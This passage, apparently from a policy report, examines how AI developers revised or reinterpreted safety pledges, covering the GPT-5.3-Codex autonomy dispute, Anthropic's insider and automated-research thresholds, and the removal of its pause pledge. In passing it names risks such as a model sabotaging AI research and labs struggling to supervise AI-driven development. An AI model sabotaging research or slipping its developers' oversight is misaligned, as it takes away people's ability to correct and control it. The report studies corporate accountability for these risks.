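OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The framework calls for safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) before OpenAI uses such a model on a large scale inside the company.

The Midas Project read the clause as covering every model rated High in cybersecurity. It accused OpenAI of breaking both its own framework and California's transparency law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the required safeguards. But OpenAI wrote in the system card that the safeguards were needed only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and judged that the model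 lacked this autonomy.

The Midas Project has the stronger case under the reader test, because an informed reader would expect a safeguard that depends on two conditions to have both stated next to it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. OpenAI's reading has a sensible rationale, since a model that can't work alone for long is unlikely to carry out a serious cyberattack on its own initiative. The same rationale would have justified writing the second condition into the framework.

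OpenAI gave its interpretation of the clause alongside the first model the clause applied to, and that interpretation freed the company from a requirement. All three tests therefore point to reinterpretation, more clearly than for GPT-4.1.

OpenAI's reading also made the dispute depend on long-range autonomy, which is harder to check. The company had no direct measure of this, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already ranked first on a benchmark of autonomous work.

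OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied with the law, and it kept the model on sale. The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. That left open which of the two readings was correct, and in August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework.

### Insiders and the ASL-3 Security Standard

Until May 2025, Anthropic's standard against the theft of model weights explicitly excluded only one group of insiders, "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an expert employee working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 of its policy, effective 14 May, excluded insiders who were either sophisticated or state-compromised. Anthropic's web page called this "a minor revision, amending a footnote". Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated the standard for the first time.

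A reader of the old footnote would have concluded that the standard had to stop a skilled employee from stealing the weights for personal gain. The new footnote removed that requirement. The change made the standard easier to meet just before it took effect.

Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog, reproduced in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The weapons risk at this level involves many people getting access to an unguarded model. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many requests, than through theft. It added that too few employees could steal a model to affect the risk much. For automated AI research, the concern was mostly sabotage by the model itself, which does not require theft.

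These are reasonable arguments, but the one about weapons doesn't account for a single employee stealing the weights and posting them online, which would give large numbers of people an unguarded model without any jailbreak. Anthropic could also have made all of these arguments in October 2024, when it last revised the standard, since none of them depends on anything it reported learning from Claude Opus 4.

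Anthropic named both the old and new exclusions, so readers could see exactly what had changed. That makes the change an announced revision, though it still fails all three tests for a clarification.

### A checkpoint and a missing number

Anthropic's first policy had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and keep running without human help. A model that reached it would need the ASL-3 safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the threshold with a "checkpoint" in version 2.0 of the policy. Reaching the checkpoint would lead to more testing and faster preparation of stronger safeguards, but would not require the safeguards themselves.

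Anthropic explained that it had set the original threshold so that it would have one while it learned more about the threats. It now believed that abilities at that level did not call for ASL-3. The change altered what the pledge required and gave the company more freedom. The timing is better than in the insider case, because Anthropic still held all its models to the ASL-2 baseline and had not reported that any of them had reached the threshold. The same revision added a threshold for models that can significantly speed up AI research. Of the cases here, this one looks most like a company correcting an early guess.

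In September 2025, Google DeepMind removed the example of a doubled rate ("2x") from its "sharpened" threshold for AI research. This change is smaller but harder to interpret. The example had only illustrated what counted as substantial acceleration, and under Zhu's rule, dropping an example does not alter a requirement, so one could argue that the requirement had stayed the same.

An informed reader would still have relied on the number, since without it "substantially" could mean almost anything. Replacing the fixed comparison period with "historical rates" also means that if progress speeds up for several years, those years eventually become part of the history, and the same pace looks less exceptional. Google DeepMind had not reported reaching the threshold, so there is no sign that it changed the definition to keep a particular model below it. But an outsider who measured a doubling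 today could no longer show that the threshold had been crossed, whereas a sharper definition would have made that easier to show.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic kept its number but has changed nearly all the terms around it. The threshold for AI research that it added in October 2024 had two parts, which it split into separate levels in version 2.1. A model would reach the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the upper level if it could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling".

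Anthropic defined dramatic acceleration as two years of progress in a single year, based on the average pace from 2018 to 2024. It measured progress in effective compute, which combines the gains from larger computers and better algorithms. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines the gap between two models as how many times more compute a team would have needed to match the later model using the algorithms available at the time of the earlier one.

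On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower level, AI R&D-4, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, to avoid relying on that judgement alone.

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy and dropped the entry-level researcher test, which it was finding hard to pass. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has a single threshold for automated research, which a model would reach if it could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. A separate threshold, for AI systems that have the access and ability to commit serious sabotage, took over much of the purpose of AI R&D-4. Anthropic plans to publish risk reports for that threshold, which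 is close to what it had already done for Opus 4.6.

Anthropic's redlines show the changes after version 3.0 word by word.

| Version | What meets the threshold | Pace used for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 (March 2025), upper level | A year with as much progress as two normal years | Average of 2018 to 2024 |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model that could compress two years of progress into one | 2018 to 2024 |
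| 3.1 (April 2026) | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost; or a doubled rate of progress, observed or expected, that automation plausibly explains | The rate expected without significant help from AI |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | The same two routes, but the trend must now seem "likely" to bring even greater acceleration; before, it was enough that it "could" | That rate, and also the fastest sustained progress ever seen without such help |

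Anthropic described the change in version 3.1 as a clarification. Readers had pointed out that compressing two years into one could mean doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity, and Anthropic confirmed that it meant the rate of progress. The reader test supports calling this a clarification, since anyone who knew the older definition would already have understood it to mean the rate of progress.

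Besides settling that question, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced a fixed historical period, 2018 to 2024, with an estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI. Outsiders can try to measure the pace of progress in those years, but they can only guess at what it would have been without AI. Anthropic's two accounts of the update also differ slightly. On its web page, Anthropic wrote that neither of its two updates significantly changed the substance of the policy, but in the policy's changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold.

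Version 3.1 made the threshold harder to reach by ruling out the productivity reading, as the arithmetic below shows. But it also added a second way to reach the threshold, through replacing the research staff.

Version 3.4 only made the threshold harder to meet. A speed-up now has to be a doubling by two comparisons instead of one, and further acceleration has to be likely instead of possible. Anthropic explained the change openly, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the updated threshold first among the changes to the policy. The threshold was closer to being met than ever before when version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, one week before Anthropic took stock of its models for that report.

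### What a doubled rate of progress means

Anthropic illustrates the definition with a hypothetical normal year in which compute grows 3x and algorithms become 3x more efficient, so effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9x. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one. Because growth compounds, effective compute then grows 9 × 9 = 81x, not 18x.

The example is only illustrative, but it differs from an earlier one. In version 2.0, Anthropic estimated average growth from 2018 to 2024 at about 35x a year, so a doubled rate meant roughly 35 × 35, or more than 1,000x. If 9x is now closer to the normal pace, a smaller absolute jump would meet the threshold.

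Doubling the productivity of researchers would have a much smaller effect. To reach 81x while compute still grows 3x, algorithms have to improve 27x, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one. Researchers also need compute for their experiments, so making them faster doesn't speed up their discoveries by the same amount.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how far the speed-up in research labour might exceed the resulting speed-up in algorithmic progress. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, the evaluation nonprofit, but was writing in a personal capacity. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the labour speed-up has to be the square of the algorithmic speed-up, so researchers would have to work nine times as fast to triple the pace of algorithmic progress. Good ideas also become harder to find as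 researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's rough estimate is about 10x, with wide uncertainty.

In the same model, researchers who worked twice as fast would speed up algorithmic progress by the square root of two, or about 1.4 times. Algorithms would improve 4.7x in a year instead of 3x, and effective compute would grow 14x instead of 9x, still far short of 81x. Anthropic would have met the threshold under the productivity reading when its researchers became twice as productive, but they may need to be ten times as productive to meet it under the reading the company chose. According to Cotra, Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12x from using internal models.

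Version 3.4 deals with a different situation, in which AI only keeps progress from slowing. Suppose ideas have become so scarce that effective compute would grow only 3x this year without AI, but AI tools keep growth at its previous 9x. AI has then doubled the rate of progress, since growing 9x is the same as growing 3x twice. That doubling could count towards the threshold under version 3.1, but it does not under version 3.4, because 9x is no faster than before.

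Anthropic argues for excluding this case because the threshold is meant to catch "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI speeds up the building of better AI. If AI's contribution only offsets a slowdown, progress may continue at its present pace. The argument is sound about speed, but in both situations AI would be doing a large share of the research, and a company that depends on AI to that extent has the same trouble supervising it whether or not overall progress is speeding up. Several of the measures Anthropic plans for this threshold, such as logging all critical development work, address that dependence more than speed.

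### The threshold is declared met

Outsiders had already doubted Anthropic's judgements about this threshold. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

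*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises a closer investigation that METR conducted over eleven weeks between August and October. METR's researchers examined data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Growth in training compute did not explain the change. They tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes had mattered more in late 2025.

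The estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4x if other companies' models are included. Readers can't check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could speed up other developers.

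METR also reviewed Anthropic's public statement in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this statement with the private version of the report, which METR had read. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but said an overall factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one set of figures in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

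METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold". Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. The estimate was so close to two that the choice of comparison could decide whether they had. If progress without AI would have slowed even a little, the same data might have met the April definition but not the July one.

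Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traced how Anthropic's position changed within weeks across successive versions of the prospectus for its planned share listing. On 2 November Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it wrote that it had met it, and that it was judging by its overall pace of progress and "what we expect from future models", not by anything it had observed in current ones. In a system card dated 9 November, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible, because the system card was about a single model and the prospectus was about the direction of the company's research.

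This counts against the most cynical view of redefinition, that a company will keep moving a threshold so that it never applies. In August, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, had predicted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that developers would change or ignore a threshold if a model crossed it in a way that seemed harmless, but would act as if a model had crossed it when the danger was obvious. Anthropic's November decision fits the second half of that prediction. The company could have waited for clearer measurements, but the word "expect" in its definition gave it grounds not to.

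By then, however, meeting the threshold required less of Anthropic. The company had removed its pledge to pause in February, and its plans for this threshold are security research, comprehensive logging, better testing and reports open to outside review. It had launched the security research by April. It also lists stricter measures, but as recommendations for the whole industry that it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic does promise to delay development in some circumstances, for example if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It is hard to know whether Anthropic would have declared the threshold met as readily if that had meant stopping work.

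Anthropic did take one costly step soon afterwards, pausing the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its published plans for the threshold do not include such a pause, so the November determination alone does not explain it.

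Zinner found Anthropic's decision about the threshold only in the prospectus, with no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The prospectus does not identify the future models or give the size or date of the expected acceleration. Outsiders therefore know that Anthropic considers the term triggered, but cannot check that judgement.

### Were early terms bound to be crude?

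Companies can reply that nobody knew how to write such terms in 2023. Anthropic has made versions of this argument about replication, admitting that it needed some threshold to start with, and about automated research, which it says "has proven difficult to operationalize". The argument is largely right. A developer that could never correct a bad definition would have a strong reason to write vague ones. Mowshowitz similarly argues that companies will never write strict rules if they can never loosen them.

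Crude drafting explains why companies revise their terms. It doesn't explain why the revisions so often come late and favour the company.

| Case | Did the meaning change for an informed reader? | When | Effect on the company's freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Frontier" and GPT-4.1 | Arguably not | After release | Wider |
| Long-range autonomy and GPT-5.3-Codex | Probably | With the first model covered | Wider |
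| Insiders under ASL-3 | Yes | Eight days before activation | Wider |
| Replication "checkpoint" | Yes | Before any model was reported to reach it | Wider |
| Google DeepMind's "2x" | Probably | Before any model was reported to reach it | Wider, through vagueness |
| Automated research, 3.1 | Partly | Five weeks after version 3.0 | Mixed |
| Automated research, 3.4 | Yes | One week before a close call | Wider |

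If companies were only correcting random errors, roughly half of the corrections should have made the terms stricter, but almost none of the changes in the table did. The table is weak evidence, though, because critics look for loosened terms and seldom write about tightened ones. The pattern may also have an innocent explanation, since a cautious company that sets its first thresholds too low will mostly need to raise them later.

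The timing is harder to excuse. Mowshowitz accepts that companies should sometimes relax a rule when they have good evidence, but argues that the bar should be much higher when a model is about to trigger it, and that they should be willing to follow a rule they now think is mistaken even when it puts them at some disadvantage. A rushed company can easily persuade itself that a term was never meant to cover the model it is about to release.

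A company could improve a crude term without raising this suspicion by applying the old meaning to every model already in testing and the new one only to later models. Anthropic could have either defended Claude Opus 4 against the insiders covered by the old footnote or stated that it did not meet the old standard, and then introduced the narrower standard with its next model. For automated research, it could have reported in August whether its July models met the April definition as well as the July one.

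## Openly announced revisions

Redefining a term changes when a pledge applies. A company can also openly change what the pledge requires, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it removed its promise to pause. That promise had already failed once, in October 2024, when Anthropic weakened it without mentioning the change.

### The pause pledge in 2023

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its safety procedures. Scaling meant any broad increase in capability, whether from more computing power or better algorithms.

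Anthropic also described how a pause would work. It would test a model each time its effective compute grew fourfold, including during training. If a test suggested that the model was close to the next safety level and the safeguards for that level weren't ready, staff would stop training and check whether it was a false alarm. If it was, they would write better tests before continuing. If the model was close to the next level, Anthropic would define that level and put its security measures in place before resuming training. If the model had already passed the level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

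The company also promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training". This promise applied from the day the policy took effect because, unlike the pause itself, it did not depend on a test result.

In a footnote about classifying models, Anthropic refused to treat other companies' dangerous models as an excuse for its own, because that would encourage a "race to the bottom". But the clause on updates allowed for "a substantial loosening of these restrictions" in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, where AI could help with the defence. Even then, Anthropic would consult governments and, as far as possible, make its case publicly.

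### The 2024 rewrite and the 2025 versions

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), version 2.0, replaced the general promise to pause with a series of steps. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, Anthropic would act promptly to reduce the risk in the meantime. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could approve simpler measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers or keeping its weights on an isolated network. If no such measure was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model or delete its weights, which it expected to do rarely.

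Anthropic kept a narrower commitment to pause. If a model in training became as capable as one that already needed the ASL-3 Security Standard, Anthropic would stop training it until the standard was in place. Its promise to delete weights was also firmer than its 2023 promise, which was only to consider deletion. But Anthropic no longer had to stop whenever safeguards were missing, because two executives could approve a substitute.

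Anthropic substantially weakened its promise to prepare for a pause. It had promised to manage its finances to support one, but the revised promise was only to "set expectations with internal stakeholders" that pauses might happen, which takes almost no effort.

Anthropic widened its exception for competitors. In a new footnote, it wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and so created a serious risk for the world. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total risk, which is close to the excuse it had rejected in 2023. If it lowered its safeguards, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the exception no longer required a rogue state or an imminent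 catastrophe, since an ordinary competitor with weak safeguards could be enough.

The changelog omitted most of this. Anthropic wrote that it had changed its "procedural commitments", the section that had contained the promise about finances and the emergency exception, but all its examples were additions or expansions. The changes to the promise and the exception therefore count as partly announced. The sentence about pausing was in another section, and Zhu coded its replacement as a silent change.

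The announcement was more misleading than the changelog. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described the company as "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. A copy on a discussion forum, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, includes the words "As before, we maintain our core commitment". Both statements were true of the general principle, but most readers would have concluded that the pause pledge was unchanged.

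In 2025 Anthropic kept the weakened pledge. Version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still calls the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Version 2.2, from May, begins its rule on missing safeguards with the same words as in 2024. Neither version's changelog lists a change to the rules on pausing.

### The removal in February 2026

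Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, separates the safeguards the company plans to adopt regardless of what its competitors do from those it recommends for the whole industry. Several of the hardest requirements, such as protecting model weights from well-resourced states, now appear only among the recommendations.

Anthropic kept a few promises to delay, in an appendix about competitors.

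| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | To delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good |
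| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | No promise to delay |

The last row is not in the appendix, but it follows from the other rows. It describes the situation Anthropic says it is preparing for. The first two promises depend on what competitors are doing in private, and Anthropic may seldom know enough about that to trigger them.

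In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might pause in other situations. By July it had written that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer (Anthropic, version 3.4). It seems to have used this discretion in November when it paused the release of new advanced models, since none of the published promises clearly required it to do so.

The other replacements concern disclosure. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering public models and any internal models that pose significant additional risks. It must acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. If a decision to proceed relies heavily on a comparison with competitors, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public, nonbinding goals, although Anthropic says it will try not to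 lower a goal just because it failed to reach it.

The removal of the pledge was an announced revision. In the new policy's introduction, Anthropic contrasts its earlier commitment, which applied whatever other developers did, with the present one. Anthropic was less explicit in the accompanying blog post, which gives its reasons at length and describes "more realistic unilateral commitments" but never uses the word "pause".

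### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic's main argument is that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the one that stopped loses its ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone".

Anthropic adds in the blog post that three problems had combined. First, its tests had left it in a "zone of ambiguity", particularly about biological weapons. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial had not settled the matter, and stronger models exist by the time such trials end. Second, governments had been slow to act. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the requirements for the most capable models.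 The research organisation RAND had described its own highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, emphasises a different reason for it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He writes that the poor prospects for regulation were not new and that the main reason was to fix "design flaws" in the policy. The worst flaw was its effect on Anthropic's own judgement. The company's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to meet the matching security requirements in that time without a pause, perhaps of years, or something close to one. Declaring a threshold crossed could therefore have been extremely damaging. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant capabilities,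 although he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

This testimony is useful because an employee has little to gain by admitting such pressure. But it doesn't show that removing the pause was the best remedy. Anthropic could have kept the pause and let outsiders decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Instead, it removed the pause and made outside review compulsory only for heavily redacted reports on extremely capable models. Karnofsky says this is because such review is still experimental and suitable reviewers are hard to find.

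Karnofsky also considers whether Anthropic could have kept the old policy and invoked its exception later. He thinks staff would have been following two incompatible plans. He expects that invoking the exception would have alarmed nobody and would have taught other developers that they could drop a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. Removing the commitment early may teach them much the same lesson, though it gives the public more warning.

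### Assessments from GovAI and Zvi Mowshowitz

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund published their assessment with GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy. Their first reaction was rather negative, but they became more positive as they studied the details. They think Anthropic had three options: keep the pledge and fall behind, keep it and use the exception, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the third, because the second would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.

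Williams and Freund still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They argue that a report admitting high risk but justifying deployment will get less attention than a pause would have, because a pause is costly and therefore a believable warning. Chris Painter of METR told TIME he worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm.

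Williams and Freund suggest several promises that Anthropic could easily have added, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before deploying models above a certain level. They worry that other companies will loosen their commitments as Anthropic did, but without adopting the new reports.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is harsher about trust but agrees that Anthropic was right to be open, since breaking commitments officially is "higher integrity than silently breaking them later". But Mowshowitz argues that people had relied on the old promises, and that Anthropic should now describe its plans as intentions and stop using the word "commitment". Mowshowitz also promised to admit error publicly if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. The pause that began on 30 November is too recent to show whether it will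 meet that condition, and it covers releases, not training.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

A defender of Anthropic could argue that it did not:

1. The pledge had a revision clause, so Anthropic promised only to follow the policy until it amended it.
2. The people who relied on the pledge knew this.
3. Anthropic made the change before the pledge required it to pause.
4. It gave its reasons in public.
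5. A company that uses a known power of revision, in good time and with reasons, breaks no promise.

From the start, the policy's revision clause allowed Anthropic to amend it with its board's approval after consulting the Trust. But Anthropic wrote in the same clause that it expected most updates to be incremental, such as a new safety level or slightly different tests, and it mentioned substantial loosening only for an extreme emergency. An informed reader in 2023 would have concluded that Anthropic could adjust the pledge, but would hardly have expected it to drop the pledge because of ordinary competition. The wider exception added in 2024 doesn't clearly cover the removal either, since it allowed lower safeguards only once a competitor was creating a serious risk. When Anthropic removed the pledge, it wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

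Anthropic may not have fully followed its own procedure. In 2024 it promised to record "any differences from the prior draft" in a changelog, but the entry for version 3.0 has two sentences. One describes the update as a comprehensive rewrite, and the other links to the blog post, which left out many of the changes.

The second premise is the weakest. Anthropic had encouraged others to rely on the pledge, although people who read the whole policy knew that the company could revise it, and some sceptics never believed the pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government, called the pause commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy and said the company was adopting the policy unilaterally.

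Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied to Karnofsky that Anthropic staff had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like a sailor tied to a mast. Most of these conversations were private, so outsiders can't check them, but one exchange is public. When a critic complained that the conditions for a pause were unclear, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, answered that they were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Hubinger has since said that the comment was about where the lines were, not a claim that they would never move.

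This report does not count remarks by individual employees as pledges, but they are evidence of what people had reason to believe. Several insiders accept that the impression was misleading. Karnofsky writes that it was easy to think Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". Drake Thomas, another employee, conceded that much of the 2023 text and many staff statements gave "a much more ironclad view of these commitments" than the company now takes. He called this poor judgement, accepted a share of the blame, and agreed that the policy had played some part in recruiting people who cared about safety.

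The timing is more favourable to Anthropic. It had activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 without having to stop, and it changed the policy before declaring that a model had reached a higher level. That is much better than dropping a pledge on the day it applies. But a conditional promise can matter before its condition is met. If someone promises to drive a friend home if the last train is cancelled, then withdraws the offer at eleven at night, the friend has lost something even if the train runs. People who took jobs at Anthropic or defended it because of the pledge were in a similar position. The promise about finances doesn't fit the third premise, because it applied from the first day and Anthropic dropped it in 2024.

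Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, and Thomas recalls that staff could read early discussions of a similar approach the month before. The public learned of the change about a year later. A company needs time to debate a policy, but during that year people outside were relying on a pledge that some of those responsible for it wanted to replace.

Some of Anthropic's reasons rest on things it learned after 2023, such as how ambiguous its tests would be. But competition was already a known concern that year. METR warned in its first article on such policies that careful developers might slow down while others rushed ahead, and Anthropic said in a footnote that competitors' models would not excuse its own. Even when a company has a good reason to break a promise, it has still broken it. Mowshowitz quotes Habryka, who thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was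 right to abandon it, but that the company should answer for having made the promise.

A common view in the philosophy of promising is that a promise gives the other person a claim, and only that person can release the promiser from it, so a promiser who announces a change of mind and explains it well is still bound. Anthropic addressed its pledge to the public, which cannot meet to grant a release, and there is no sign that it asked the employees, officials or supporters who had relied on the pledge for one. It consulted the Long-Term Benefit Trust under its own rules, but nobody outside the company had authorised the Trust to release Anthropic on their behalf.

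The defender can reply that a pledge to nobody in particular is a statement of policy, not a promise. That is hard to reconcile with the word "commit", or with Anthropic telling a government that the pledge was the most notable part of its policy. A better reply is that a promise can include conditions under which it doesn't apply. Someone who says "I'll come unless it rains" needs no release when it rains. This is right, but only if the other person understood the condition, so the argument returns to the first two premises.

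The argument therefore holds for people who had studied the revision clause and never expected the pause to survive real pressure, but not for people whom Anthropic or its staff had assured that the pause was firm. Anthropic probably did break a promise to those it had assured, even if dropping the pledge was the right decision.

### A clause at OpenAI and a measure at Meta

OpenAI's revision of April 2025 was smaller and arguably cleaner. It added a section to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protections. To use this section, OpenAI must confirm that such a release has happened, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Zhu classes the revision as an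 announced weakening because OpenAI disclosed the new section in the changelog.

This clause resembles the exception Anthropic had added six months earlier, but OpenAI disclosed it much more clearly. If OpenAI uses the clause, it will not have to change the framework again or break it. Outsiders will then have to judge whether the other company's safeguards were worse, which may be difficult.

If several developers have clauses that let them loosen their safeguards in response to the least careful one, a single reckless release could weaken protections at all of them. OpenAI limits this risk by requiring its safeguards to remain more protective than the other developer's, but a company can meet that condition with safeguards only slightly better than very weak ones.

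In April 2026, Meta changed a central rule, its measure for high-risk models, from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Previously, a high-risk rating ruled out release for as long as the rating stood. Meta can now release a model with that rating if it considers its mitigations good enough, a judgement that outsiders can't easily check.

Meta had already reworded its rule about withholding models in March 2025, when it replaced the published file without notice. This time it disclosed the change and listed both the old measure and the new one in its changelog. In the same revision, Meta strengthened 13 existing commitments and weakened, removed or relocated 11. These similar totals don't show what each commitment did or how important the change to the withholding rule was.

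### What the law requires companies to explain

California's SB 53 requires companies to publish a justification for each material modification to their frameworks. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to send the AI Office a changelog of how and why their frameworks changed, and to reassess the frameworks at least once a year. Neither text requires a company to identify every commitment it has changed.

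An announcement can explain why a framework changed without listing every change, or list a change without explaining it. Anthropic's post on version 3.0 justifies the revision, but a reader could finish it without learning that Anthropic had dropped its promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Meta's line about high-risk models states the old and new rules exactly but doesn't explain why deployment had become acceptable.

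The EU's rule that companies explain "how" a framework changed comes closer to requiring a list of changes. But a company could probably comply by writing "we made our safeguard requirements more flexible", which doesn't identify the requirements or show how much they changed. About a third of the changes Zhu studied had only this kind of description.

There is no sign yet that California's law has made accounts more complete. Of the revisions that came with accounts, three were finished before the law took effect in January 2026 and five after. Companies left 60% of material changes unannounced or only partly announced in the first three, and 67% in the later five. With so few revisions, the difference could easily come from which companies happened to revise their frameworks, and Zhu draws no causal conclusion.

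California's duty to justify changes may not cover the most important ones. Anthropic handles legal requirements that go beyond its Responsible Scaling Policy in separate documents, including its Frontier Compliance Framework. The duty may therefore apply only to that framework, in which case Anthropic could have removed the pause pledge without being legally required to explain why. In the framework, Anthropic promises the justification that California requires and voluntarily adds a changelog.

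Zhu proposes requiring companies to list each material change and its direction, so that readers can check the list against the text. A redline would meet the requirement automatically, although readers would still have to find the edits that matter. Listing changes individually seems to help. Across the eight revisions that companies gave an account of, those that listed more items tended to leave a smaller share of changes unannounced (a rank correlation of −0.58). The length of the account was more weakly correlated with that share (−0.24). Eight cases are too few for a precise estimate.

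A list of revisions can be short. For the October 2024 change to the pause pledge, one line would have been enough: "We no longer promise to pause whenever safeguards are missing, and may use interim measures instead (weaker)."

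## Which features of a pledge predict how it fails

The same company can loosen one pledge silently and another openly. Meta replaced its framework file without comment in March 2025, but thirteen months later it listed the old and new versions of a central rule in its changelog. The form of each pledge may explain the difference, since some pledges are much easier to change unnoticed than others.

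This section covers only how pledges fail when they do. Nobody has a full list of the pledges AI companies have made, including the ones they kept, so the documented failures can't show which features make a pledge last.

### Four hypotheses

1. A pledge that appears only on a web page without a version number tends to fail through a quiet edit. The new text replaces the old at the same address, and readers see no sign that an earlier version existed.
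2. A pledge with a date or a countable output tends to fail as a visible missed deadline. Anyone can check whether a report has appeared, and a company has more trouble explaining away a date than a vague term. If the pledge sets a numerical limit, the equivalent is a result that openly exceeds it.
3. A pledge with a trigger that only the company can judge tends to fail through reinterpretation. The company holds the test results and decides what they mean, so it can leave the text alone and conclude that the condition has not been met.
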